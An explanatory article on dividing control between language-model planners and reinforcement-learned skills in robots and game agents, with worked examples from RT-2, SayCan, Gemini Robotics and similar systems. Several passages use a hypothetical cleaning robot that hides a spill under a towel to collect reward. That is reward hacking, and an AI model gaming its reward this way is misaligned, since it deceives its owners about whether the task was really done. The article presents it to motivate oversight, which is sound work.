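# How control is divided between language models and reinforcement learning in robots and software agents

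## The components and the kinds of control they can hold

Many robots and software agents combine a large language model with components trained by reinforcement learning. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Engineers use it to interpret instructions and to plan. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each makes up for a weakness of the other. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning handles natural language badly, and that a pre-trained language model cannot by itself learn from interacting with an environment.

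Suppose a household robot has wheels, a camera, and an arm with a gripper, and its owner tells it to clean up a spill. Its software has to identify "the spill" as the orange juice by the fridge, choose the rag over the vacuum cleaner, and decide several times a second how far to move the gripper next. Different components can handle these decisions, and their outputs can conflict. The language model may rate wiping as the best next step while a learned estimate gives it almost no chance of success, because the rag is still in the drawer. An *arbitration rule* determines which action the robot executes when such a conflict occurs.

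### Policy, reward and value

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) lays out the standard vocabulary, which divides time into steps. At step $t$ the robot observes a state $s_t$, such as the camera image and the position of the arm, and takes an action $a_t$, such as a small movement of the gripper. One step later it receives a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$, and observes a new state. The robot chooses its actions using a *policy*, written $\pi$, which is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the reward at each step. Suppose its author sets the reward to 1 at the moment the floor becomes dry and 0 at every other step.

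Training aims at the *return*, the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much delay reduces the value of a reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a floor that becomes dry on the tenth step is worth $0.9^9$, about 0.39, and one that becomes dry on the twentieth is worth about 0.14. Training therefore favours fast wiping, even though the reward function has no term for speed.

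A *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the robot follows policy $\pi$ from there on. It obeys a recursive rule, a Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = E\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s, \pi \,\right]$$

The value of a state equals, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A learning program can therefore correct its estimate after a single step, without waiting for the task to end. A related function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return of taking action $a$ first and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 and the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, the value of a state is the probability of success from there.

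Reward and value hold different kinds of control, though they are easy to confuse. The reward function defines what counts as good. The value function is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow, so it can be wrong. It also describes one particular policy, so if engineers replace the wiping policy, the old values still describe the previous one. Even a perfectly accurate value function does not protect against a bad reward. If the reward function gives reward whenever the camera detects no liquid, the robot can earn it by dropping a towel over the puddle. This is *reward hacking*, earning high reward by behaviour that the reward's author did not want.

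### Skills, and the planner that calls them

A *skill* is a trained policy for one short task, such as picking up a rag, that another component can call. The *planner*, which companies often call an orchestrator, chooses subgoals or skills and acts at the slower rate. In Google's Gemini Robotics 2, for example, the planner is a language model. The *executor* turns a subgoal into actions and acts at the faster rate. A *handover* is the moment when control passes from one component or skill to another.

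Sutton and his co-authors supplied the mathematics for this division in 1999, with the *options framework*. An option has three parts, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- a starting condition $I$, the set of states in which the option is available;
- a policy $\pi$, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a stopping condition $\beta$, which gives for every state the probability that the option ends there.

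For "pick up the rag", $I$ could contain the states in which the rag is in view, and $\beta$ could be 1 once the rag is in the gripper or out of sight. Sutton and colleagues give a similar example of a robot docking with its charger. The docking policy needs to work only where the charger is visible, and the option ends when the robot docks or leaves that region. Adding a time limit requires a small extension, because the stopping condition must then depend on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state.

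The planner is itself a policy, but one that picks options. According to the paper, the options for picking up an object and for putting it down may prescribe different actions in the same state. So even with every network fixed, a camera image does not determine what the arm does next, because the action also depends on which option the planner started earlier.

If an option runs for $k$ steps, the planner makes no decision during those steps, and its arithmetic has to allow for the gap. The best achievable value of choosing option $o$ in state $s$ is

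$$Q(s,o) = E\left[\, r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k}, o') \,\right]$$

The planner discounts rewards collected along the way as usual and multiplies rewards after the handover by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ again, that factor is about 0.35 if fetching the rag takes 10 steps and about 0.07 if fetching the mop takes 25. A planner that discounted by 0.9 once per decision would treat the two errands as equally quick, so it would not penalize a slow executor.

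Planning with skills takes much less computation, but it also limits what the planner can achieve, so whoever chooses the skills has some control over the outcome. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms, using skills that walk to a doorway. When the goal was a doorway, two rounds of planning with these skills were enough to find a complete and optimal policy, while two rounds with single steps had valued only the cells near the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the doorway skills alone could never completely solve the task, because every skill ends at a door. They guarantee that a planner with correct models of its skills achieves the best result those skills allow, which can fall short of the best result possible. A spill robot with skills for reaching the sink and grasping the rag, but none for wiping, will not get the floor dry however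 good its language model is.

The framework also lets the planner interrupt an option before it finishes. At every step, the planner can compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping and choosing again, and switch when stopping is worth more. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected return, and raises it wherever there is some chance of reaching a state in which the switch happens. In one navigation task, the best route that ran every option to completion took 600 steps. Allowing interruption of the same options reduced this to 474, compared with 425 for the best route in single movements. The proof assumes that the planner compares true values. Learned values contain errors, so a planner that uses them can interrupt an option that was about to succeed.

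### What the language-based models take in and put out

A language model takes in text and outputs text. A vision-language model also takes in images, but it still outputs text, which cannot move a motor by itself. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is built on a vision-language model, but it takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot motions.

The term comes from RT-2, a July 2023 model from Google DeepMind. Its immediate predecessor, PaLM-E, wrote commands in English, such as an order to move a blue block to the left, and a smaller model on the robot translated them into motion. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), the plan for RT-2 was to remove the smaller model and train the large one to control the robot directly.

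*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) treats robot motions as words. The model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and outputs eight integers. Six encode how far the gripper should move along and turn about three axes, one encodes how far it should open, and one encodes whether to end the episode. The range of each continuous quantity is divided into 256 equal bins. While the model controls the robot, the software restricts its vocabulary to valid action codes, so it cannot output a sentence. The robot makes the small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats, possibly dozens of times for one task. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, completed one to three cycles a second, and a version with 5 billion completed about five.

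RT-2 learned by imitation, without a reward function. Its training data combined demonstrations that 13 robots collected over 17 months in an office kitchen with image and text data from the web. So a policy need not come from reinforcement learning, and the label "vision-language-action (VLA) model" describes a model's inputs and outputs, not how it was trained.

RT-2's results separate two kinds of control that a single network can hold, choosing what to move and where, and controlling the motion itself. On tasks like those in the demonstrations, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same robot data. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as the next-best systems. But Brohan and colleagues found that the web data gave the robot no new motions. It changed which object the arm went for and where the object ended up, while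 the demonstrations still determined how the arm moved. By that logic, a model of this kind might use web knowledge to identify the juice on the floor but be unable to wipe it up if no demonstration included wiping.

One variant of RT-2 writes a short plan in words before it outputs the numbers that encode the robot's motion. When asked to bring the user a drink, it wrote that it would pick a can of 7up and then output the motion. A single network does both the planning and the execution, with no rule to arbitrate between them. The output format does not force the numbers to match the plan, and the evidence that the plan helps is qualitative. Google DeepMind presented the variant as an advance on SayCan, an earlier system that weighs a language model's preference against a learned value, because SayCan's language model planned without visual input.

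VLAs have since spread. The newsletter Construction Physics names Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use them. Many other hybrids use a *frozen model*, a language model that gets no further training on the task. A frozen model is easy to add, but Cao and colleagues note that when it supplies a learner's representation of the scene, that representation cannot adapt to the task.

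### Four questions to ask of any hybrid

Knowing which networks a robot contains does not reveal how control divides among them. Four questions do most of that work, where "who" can mean a person or a component:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who sets the reward?
3. Who issues the action?
4. Who can stop or replace it?

The owner's instruction leaves much of the goal open. A language model that turns "clean up the spill" into fetching the rag, wiping the floor and rinsing the rag has set three subgoals that the owner never named. Who sets the reward is a separate question, because training follows the reward even when it differs from the instruction. A robot rewarded when no puddle is visible can learn to cover the puddle with a towel, even though the goal was a dry floor. Nobody set a reward for RT-2.

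The component whose output reaches the motors controls the action. A planner that selects "wipe" influences the action but doesn't issue it, so the executor can still wipe the wrong part of the floor.

Control over stopping can be held by the widest range of components and people. A skill can end when its own stopping condition is met, when the planner interrupts it, or when the owner presses a button. Engineers can also add a *shield*, a separate check that blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety condition, such as moving the arm while a child is within reach. In RT-2, the policy signals success by outputting the integer that ends the episode. The same network therefore chooses the actions and determines when the task is done, so if it classifies a wet floor as dry, no other part of the model can detect the error.

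### Control during training and control during operation

All four answers can change between training and operation. In Eureka, a language model writes the code of a reward function, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on it. The language model may no longer be running once the robot is deployed. Its choices remain in the policy's weights, but it cannot respond to anything that happens. Similarly, RT-2's human demonstrators chose all of the robot's motions, but only during data collection.

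The difference matters most when the robot's behavior needs correcting. If the owner finds that the robot hides puddles under towels, rewriting the reward function won't change that behavior until engineers retrain the policy, whereas a planner can replace a bad instruction at the next handover.

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study by Hu and Sadigh which suggests that whether a language model's guidance works can depend on when it is given. In their system, Instruct-RL, a language model rates possible actions according to a person's instruction, and training pulls the policy towards those ratings. This produced strong policies that fitted the person's preferences in a negotiation game and the cooperative card game Hanabi. Adding the ratings to agents that had already finished training brought no meaningful improvement. Two games are limited evidence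 about robots, but the results suggest that advice during training and advice during operation may not be interchangeable.

### How two surveys from 2024 sorted the field

Both surveys predate much of the current work, and they classify studies differently. Cao and colleagues classify them by the language model's role. It can be an information processor, which translates observations or instructions into a form the reinforcement learner can use; a reward designer; a decision-maker; or a generator, which simulates the environment or explains the policy. Pternea and colleagues classify their 24 studies by which model helps the other. Ten use reinforcement learning to improve a language model (RL4LLM), ten use a language model to help train a reinforcement learner through its reward, goals or policy (LLM4RL), and four combine models that were trained separately (RL+LLM).

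The schemes agree on Eureka, which Cao and colleagues class as a reward designer and Pternea and colleagues place in the reward branch of LLM4RL. They diverge on systems that act. The decision-maker role includes RT-2's method, in which the model's output drives the motors; SayCan, whose language model only helps to select skills; and Instruct-RL, whose language model is used during training. The term "decision-maker" therefore doesn't specify which component issues the action when the robot is running.

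Pternea and colleagues handle timing better, since they separate help during training (LLM4RL) from help during operation (RL+LLM). But their LLM4RL class, though defined by help during training, includes a system by Carta and colleagues in which the language model is the policy and picks every action during operation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, and after 250,000 training steps it reaches a success rate of about 80% in a text-based grid world. The survey also leaves out work on language models as autonomous agents in their own right, which excludes many of today's software agents.

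Neither scheme classifies systems by who can stop them. Cao and colleagues recommend that people be able to step in when an agent breaks preset rules, but only as safety advice.

The table applies the four questions to the main architectures. The reward column refers to training, and the last two columns to operation.

| Architecture | Who sets the goal | Who sets the reward | Who issues the action | Who can stop or replace it |
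|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner with trained skills (Gemini Robotics 2) | A person gives the task; the planner sets subgoals | Engineers, skill by skill; nobody, where skills imitate demonstrations | The executor | The skill's stopping condition; the planner, at a handover or by interrupting |
| Language model's preference combined with a learned value (SayCan) | A person gives the task; the combined score picks the next step | Engineers, for the skills and their values | The selected skill | The skill's stopping condition; the next round of scoring |
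| Language model writes the reward (Eureka) | A person describes the task | The language model, in code | The policy trained on that reward | Only checks that engineers add; the language model may be absent |
| Single VLA trained by imitation (RT-2) | A person; in one variant the model also writes a plan | Nobody | The VLA | The VLA's own signal to end; a person or shield outside it |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to act (Carta and colleagues' system) | The author of the task | The author of the training environment | The language model | Software around the model, where engineers provide it |

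## The language model sets subgoals and trained skills carry them out

Control passes back and forth between the language model, which plans, and the trained skills, which act. For the spill, the planner might receive a camera image and a short record of what the robot has done. It outputs a subgoal, such as wiping the floor by the fridge, and a trained skill works on it for several seconds. Some component then has to determine whether the floor is dry, and the planner chooses again.

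Engineers have to decide what information the planner receives, what form its output takes, how long a subgoal stays in effect, which component marks it finished, and what happens when it fails. These choices determine how much control the planner has in practice. A planner that can change its subgoal only every three minutes can't correct a robot that is wiping and missing the puddle, however well it interprets the scene. In current systems, the planner's output is a number that picks a skill from a list, a sentence for a vision-language-action model (VLA), or settings for a conventional controller.

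### Picking a skill by number

In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) tested the numbered list at the game company Electronic Arts. They built a video game in which two teams of two fight over a randomly placed zone. A team wins by holding the zone for a total of 8 seconds, and it loses half its progress whenever one of its players dies. The match is a draw if neither team has won after 60 seconds.

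One frozen language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, directs both players on a team. It receives only text. For each player, the prompt gives health, distance to the zone, any visible enemy, the nearest health pickup and the current skill, mostly in coarse categories such as near, middle and far. The model replies with one number per player, which stands for one of four skills: navigating to the zone, fighting, securing the zone, or retreating to a health pickup.

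Engineers trained each skill separately by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, with its own reward function. For instance, the retreat policy receives a reward of 10 for collecting a health pickup, and the fighting policy receives 3 for a kill. The language model only determines which of the four policies runs and has no influence on their training or rewards.

The components run at three different rates. The language model makes a decision about every half second, or 2 times a second (2 Hz). The skills act at 12.5 Hz and the game's physics runs at 50 Hz. One planner decision therefore governs

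$$\frac{12.5}{2} = 6.25$$

skill actions per player on average, and 25 steps of physics. In a full 60-second game the planner makes about 120 decisions, while each player takes 750 actions. Between two decisions the skill alone does the aiming, dodging and shooting.

No component signals that a skill is finished. Each skill runs until Gemma's next reply, which may select the same skill again. In the options framework, this means Gemma can interrupt a skill every half second. Sutton and colleagues' guarantee about interruption doesn't apply, because Gemma receives no estimate of how likely a skill is to succeed. Hösch and colleagues list this missing estimate and occasional premature switching among the possible reasons their system did not do better. They also suspect that some switches put the new skill in a situation its training never covered.

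The system played against two opponents. One was a *behavior tree*, a set of hand-written rules checked in order of priority: retreat when health is low, then secure the zone, then fight, then navigate. The other was a single policy that learned the whole game by reinforcement learning over 30 million steps. Each pair of teams played 1,000 games.

| Match-up | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
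|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior tree v. language model with skills | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |
| Behavior tree v. single policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Language model with skills v. single policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |

The single policy clearly lost to both. It fought best of the three, with about two kills per death against 0.9 for the language model's team and 0.4 for the tree, but it neglected the zone. Its reward function may have encouraged this by giving 3 for every kill and 10 for a win. The single policy also received only one player's local observations, whereas the language model received the state of both players, so some of the language model's advantage could come from the extra information rather than the division into skills.

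#### Why p = 0.103 does not show equivalence

Hösch and colleagues call the language model's team "statistically equivalent" to the behavior tree because a test of the difference gave p = 0.103. This means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. By the usual threshold of one in twenty, that is too often to rule out luck. However, this result is not evidence that the teams are equally good, since a study that is too small will also fail to rule out luck even when there is a real difference.

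The reported value matches a test on the 979 games that one side won, 515 to 464. The 95% confidence interval for the tree's lead runs from about −1 to +11 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no lead and with one that any game designer would notice. Demonstrating equivalence would have required setting in advance the largest gap that counts as negligible, then showing that all the plausible values lie within it. The study would fail with a limit of 5 points, because the observed gap is 5.1. A test of this size would also miss a true lead of 5 points roughly six times in ten. The tree is probably somewhat stronger, but 1,000 games are too few to determine by how much.

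Even that lead may not reflect planning alone. The tree's players hit with 96% of their shots, while the language model's players hit with 32%. The paper describes both teams as using the same four skills but the tree's controls as rule-based, so the teams may also differ in how they execute those skills.

The prompt that Hösch and colleagues give the language model contains many rules, although they conclude that the model coordinates the team "without manual rule engineering". It instructs the model to secure only from inside the zone, to retreat only at critical health, and to have one player stand guard while the other holds the zone. The behavior tree encodes much the same advice. The researchers therefore still wrote some rules by hand, in English rather than code, and they did not test how the model plays without them.

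The ranking changed when the teams played against people. In a study with 15 participants, the language model's team won 25.6% of its 90 games, the behavior tree 13.3% and the single policy 1.1%. Nine participants picked the language model's team as the most human-like, five the single policy and one the tree. Several had noticed that the tree's players always went for a pickup at the same level of health, a habit human players can exploit. The language model switched between skills in more varied ways. Still, its average score for human-likeness was 2.8 out of 5, below the neutral mark, and its 90 games are not independent results because the same 15 people played them.

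### Giving a sentence to a VLA

A numbered list can contain only the skills that engineers have trained. Google DeepMind's robots use ordinary language instead. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes two models. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning), is a vision-language model. It takes in the user's request and feedback from the robot's surroundings, can search the web, and outputs instructions in English. The executor, Gemini Robotics 1.5, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

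DeepMind's example is a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes are suitable, and instructs the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA divides this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and can divide those again into single motions, such as closing the gripper. It writes these steps in words before it moves. Both models therefore plan, at different scales. In one run, a water bottle slipped out of a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, and the VLA's next written step was to pick it up with the left hand. A planner that only sends instructions like "pack the bottle" does not need information about the slip.

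The planner and the VLA also share control over when a step ends. The planner checks for success and decides when to move on, but the VLA can move on by itself. In one case, after it had grasped a tennis ball, its written goal changed from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag. If the two models differ on whether a step is complete, the planner's next instruction presumably prevails, since the planner calls the VLA as a tool.

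The team tested the planner's contribution on eight long tasks with two types of robot, using a progress score that gives credit for partial completion. The VLA working alone, with its written steps switched on, scored at most 44%. With the planner, it often scored near 80%. When the team replaced the specialized planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, scores on the more complex tasks fell to roughly half. So an executor that can divide up its own instructions still benefits from a separate planner, but not every capable language model is good at planning for it.

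Gemini Robotics 2, which DeepMind announced on July 30, 2026, keeps this layout. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the new VLA can control an entire humanoid, including its legs and five-fingered hands, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper body. The new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks with people, chooses the steps and tracks progress over tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A smaller VLA runs on the robot itself for use in places without a reliable network.

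*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can connect the planner to a VLA, or any other control software, by declaring it as a tool, which the planner calls as it would call a web search. In one demonstration, the planner called the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. DeepMind also tested the planner with a person operating the robot by remote control instead of a VLA. The planner can work out the next step while the current motion continues, so the robot needn't stop to wait, but the planner is then reasoning about a scene that the executor is still changing.

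Much therefore depends on how well the planner tracks progress. Hansen and Xu report two tests of this. In the first, ER 2 assigned each frame of a video to one of five bands of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In the second, it had to identify the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. The Electronic Arts skills would take 12 actions in that time. This timing is good enough for deciding when to rinse a rag, but an extra second of pouring can cause a spill.

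A correct answer can also arrive too late. DeepMind tested success detection for the 1.5 models in real time, using the most recent answer available at each frame, and found that slow models' answers often no longer matched the scene. The timing figures for ER 2 also come from the company itself. Neither announcement gives the VLA's control rate, so the number of actions governed by each planner decision can't be calculated for these robots as it was for the Electronic Arts game.

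ER 2 also has some control over stopping, since it can halt a humanoid when a person comes near. As with RT-2, there may be no reward for anyone to set in training the executor, the 1.5 VLA. DeepMind lists its training data as recordings from three kinds of robot, plus text, images and video from the internet.

### Choosing the settings of a conventional controller

The executor can be a conventional controller instead of a neural network. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to adjust conventional controllers in two simulated systems. The first consists of eight on-ramps along an expressway in Changchun, China. The second is a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, car chargers and air conditioning that an operator manages as a single plant.

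At each ramp, a simple controller opens and closes a gate according to how densely cars fill the area where the ramp joins the road. This occupancy runs from 0 to 1. The controller closes the gate when occupancy reaches an upper threshold and reopens it at a lower one:

$$o_{\text{close}} = c + \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad o_{\text{open}} = c - \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Here $c$ is a fixed center for each ramp and $\delta$ is the gap between the thresholds. The language model influences only $\delta$, by picking a named mode for each ramp. A fixed table converts "sensitive" to 0.04, "standard" to 0.10 and "sluggish" to 0.20. A fourth mode keeps the gate open. For a ramp with a center of 0.449, the standard mode closes the gate at an occupancy of 0.499 and reopens it at 0.399. The sluggish mode moves these thresholds to 0.549 and 0.349, so the gate changes position less often.

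The language model chooses modes every 3 minutes and the controller updates each gate every minute, so each choice covers three updates per gate. In the power plant, the model decides every 30 minutes and an optimizer recalculates every 5, so each decision covers six calculations.

This interface is attractive because the planner can't order anything physically impossible. The power plant's optimizer keeps batteries and equipment within their limits whichever modes the language model picks. The optimizer may exceed the contracted limit on grid electricity or let the building get too warm, but it incurs a penalty for doing so, and some of the modes change how heavily it weighs such targets. If the language model's output is invalid, the previous modes stay in force for one more interval, but valid output is applied even if it is unwise.

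Giving frozen language models this authority brought little benefit. Gemini 3.1 Pro increased traffic flow by 0.43% over a controller left permanently on the standard setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased it by 0.13%. The best fixed combination of modes, chosen in advance, increased it by 1.45%. In the power plant, both frozen models raised costs by about 3%. He and colleagues got clear gains only after they trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the results of its decisions. It then increased traffic flow by 6.62% and cut the power plant's costs by 4.37%. They acknowledge that part of the traffic gain comes from forecasts that the language model receives and the standard controller lacks.

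The three interfaces differ in how much the planner can express and in what returns control to it:

| | Skill number | Sentence | Controller mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hösch and colleagues | *Gemini Robotics 1.5* | He and colleagues, traffic |
| Possible outputs per decision | 16 (four skills, two players) | Unlimited | 65,536 (four modes, eight ramps) |
| How long a decision stands | About 0.5 seconds | Until the planner detects success or replans | 3 minutes |
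| What the executor can do with it | Only what engineers trained | Whatever the VLA makes of the words | Only what the controller's limits allow |

If the planner picks from a short list, engineers can test every entry before the robot reaches a kitchen. If it writes a sentence instead, it can call for things nobody anticipated, including things the VLA can't do. The sentence might correctly describe "the sticky patch by the fridge", and the VLA might still wipe the wrong patch. A timer always returns control to the planner, but a success check may never report success, so it needs a time limit or some other fallback.

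### Putting a motion planner between the language model and the learner

*Plan-Seq-Learn* (Dalal, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, measured how much a success check helps. It combined a language model, a motion planner and a reinforcement learner on simulated robot arms. A *motion planner* is a conventional algorithm that searches for a path along which the arm won't hit anything. The idea is that most manipulation alternates between moving through free space and making contact with objects. Motion planners already handle the movement well, so the reinforcement learner only needs to learn the contact, which is hard to program by hand.

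The language model, GPT-4, receives a text description of the task and a list of allowed ending conditions, such as "grasp" and "place", but no image. Before the arm moves, it writes the whole plan as a list of pairs of targets and ending conditions. The plan for putting a gold nut on a gold peg is to go to the nut and grasp, then go to the peg and place. For each pair, a vision model locates the target in three dimensions, the motion planner brings the arm close to it, and the learned policy takes over.

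The policy receives only a local view, such as one from a wrist camera, because it never has to find its way across the scene. One policy handles all the stages and trains on the simulated environment's single reward for the whole task. The language model sets the order of the subgoals but has no influence on the reward.

While the policy acts, the software checks at every step whether the stage is complete, usually by comparing an object's estimated position with a threshold. If the check never succeeds, the stage times out. Dalal and colleagues compared this method with a timeout alone on a task where a robot arm had to pick up a can and put it in the right bin. After 10,000 training episodes, the version with the check succeeded 100% of the time, while the one that moved on after 25 steps, finished or not, succeeded 69% of the time and tended to dither within each stage. The half-second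 time limit in the Electronic Arts game is less risky because the language model can pick the same skill again when it expires.

On tasks with three to ten stages, Plan-Seq-Learn succeeded 95% of the time on average, while a version of SayCan with fixed, hand-written skills for picking and placing succeeded 37% of the time. On tasks that involve fitting nuts onto pegs, the rates were 97% and 35%. The fixed skills can't adjust when the arm arrives slightly off target, and small errors accumulate from stage to stage. Plan-Seq-Learn's learned policy can adjust, and it still mastered the can task when the researchers added ten times as much random error to the estimated positions as the fixed skills could tolerate.

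But the learner corrects only errors of execution. The algorithm follows GPT-4's list in order and never sends results back to GPT-4. If the plan paired the gold nut with the silver peg, the motion planner would carry the arm to the silver peg, and the policy's local view would show only that peg. Practice can't change the list, so the results depend on the plan being right at the start. Of the language models Dalal and colleagues tried, only GPT-4 wrote correct plans for every task, and the researchers deleted any parts of a plan it had hallucinated.

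They also compared their system with MoPA-RL, which gives the learner more control by letting it decide when to call the motion planner. MoPA-RL solved many of the same tasks but needed more practice, even though it received exact positions from the simulator instead of images. It had to learn when and where to travel as well as how to handle the object.

### Letting the language model decide what to learn

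In all these systems, people decide which parts of a task a policy has to learn. *RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives that decision to a language model in the video game Minecraft. One copy of GPT-4, the "slow agent", divides a task into smaller actions and judges which of them a program could carry out. A second copy, the "fast agent", writes Python code for those actions. A third language model compares the game before and after each piece of code runs and reports whether the code worked. A policy trained with reinforcement learning carries out the actions that the code can't.

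Harvesting a log took three rounds. In the first, the slow agent tried to have everything coded, and the success rate was 0%. In the second, it chose code for walking to a tree, aiming at it and attacking it 20 times, but the aiming code failed. In the third, it kept the code for walking and attacking and left the rest to the learner. The prompt encourages this process by instructing the model to divide an action further, or give up on coding it, after a failure.

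Some of the code runs directly, as a fixed step in a sequence. The rest becomes an extra action that the learner can choose alongside the game's ordinary ones. An extra action such as "attack 20 times" is what Sutton and colleagues call an option. The language model defines the action, and the learned policy determines when to use it. The extra action greatly shortens the search. A learner choosing at random among ten actions would attack 20 times in a row about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, but with the extra action it needs to make only one choice.

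On four tasks, reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, and code alone succeeded at most 13% of the time. Combining the two succeeded between 32% and 93% of the time after three rounds. The extra rounds helped on three of the tasks and made no difference on the fourth. Liu and colleagues also tried having the language model write reward functions instead of new actions. New actions succeeded 58.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for reward functions, and left the agent stuck in a loop about half as often. The comparison covers only tasks in which the language model already knew which actions were useful, and the researchers limit their claim to such tasks.

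The hardest test was obtaining a diamond, which requires a long chain of mining, crafting and smelting. RL-GPT succeeded in 8% of attempts after 3 million training steps, while DreamerV3, which uses only reinforcement learning, succeeded in 2% after 100 million. The language model's division of the work saved a great deal of training, but RL-GPT still fell far short of the 60% success rate of a system that ran human-written code for each subtask.

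## Combining the language model's preference with a learned value

A planner that only names the next skill may choose wiping while the rag is still in the drawer. Engineers can prevent this by giving each skill two scores, one for how well it suits the instruction and one for how likely it is to succeed right now. An arbitration rule then combines the scores.

### SayCan multiplies the two scores

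Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented the best-known system of this kind. SayCan controlled a wheeled robot with one arm in a Google office kitchen. It had a list of skills, each with a short name such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill $a$, the software multiplied two numbers, and the robot ran the skill with the highest product:

$$p(a) \times c(a)$$

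Here $p(a)$ is the probability a language model gives to the skill's name as the next step in a plan for the instruction, and $c(a)$ is the estimated probability that the skill will succeed from the current state. Multiplying them makes sense if a failed skill never helps, and if $p(a)$ is the chance that a successful one does. The product is then proportional to the chance that running the skill brings the task closer to completion.

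The software gives the language model, Google's PaLM, 17 worked examples followed by the instruction. It then calculates how probable each skill name on a fixed list is as a continuation, so the model can't output a skill that isn't on the list. After the robot runs the selected skill, the software adds its name to the plan and scores the whole list again, repeating this until it selects "done".

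The website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a case where the two scores conflict. The language model ranked picking up the sponge first, but the estimated chance of success was low, so the robot chose "find a sponge" instead. In response to "I spilled something, can you help?", the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the user and stopped. Its list of skills didn't include wiping, so the user still had to clean the floor.

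#### What reinforcement learning contributed

It's easy to assume that reinforcement learning trained SayCan's movements. In the main experiments it trained only one of the success estimates:

| Skill | What moves the robot | Where the success estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | A policy trained by imitation | A value function trained by reinforcement learning |
| Go to or find something | A conventional navigation planner, with known locations | A formula based on distance |
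| Put down an object | A conventional motion planner | Fixed at 1 |
| Done | Nothing | Fixed at 0.1 |

The picking policy learned from 68,000 demonstrations and 12,000 successful attempts by earlier policies. People recorded the demonstrations by remote control on 10 robots over 11 months. The value function learned mostly in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) describes the same split. Ahn and colleagues had also trained policies by reinforcement learning, but the imitation policies succeeded more often at that stage.

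This creates a mismatch. SayCan's value function estimates how well a reinforcement-learning policy would do, while a different policy moves the real arm. Its raw output also isn't a usable probability. It was around 0.2 when a pick was impossible and around 0.5 when one succeeded, so the researchers rescaled it:

$$c = \frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2}$$

They clip the result to between 0 and 1. A raw value of 0.35 becomes a success estimate of 0.5. They chose the two endpoints by trial, and this choice partly sets the balance between the language model and the learned value.

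#### How well it worked

The robot received 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the skills had been trained, human raters judged that SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so planning transferred to the new room much better than execution did.

Without the success estimates, the share of instructions planned correctly in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The estimates therefore halved the errors, from 33% to 16%, which is a more accurate description than the claim in the paper's introduction that they nearly double performance. Most of the benefit came where the robot's situation mattered. On 11 instructions that tested this, such as putting down a can that the robot might or might not already be holding, SayCan planned 7 correctly with the estimates and 2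 without. On 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, it planned 93% correctly with or without the estimates.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. On long tasks, the language model often ended the plan too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. This happened even though "done" had a fixed success estimate of 0.1, so it had to be more than ten times as probable under the language model as any skill with an estimate of 1.

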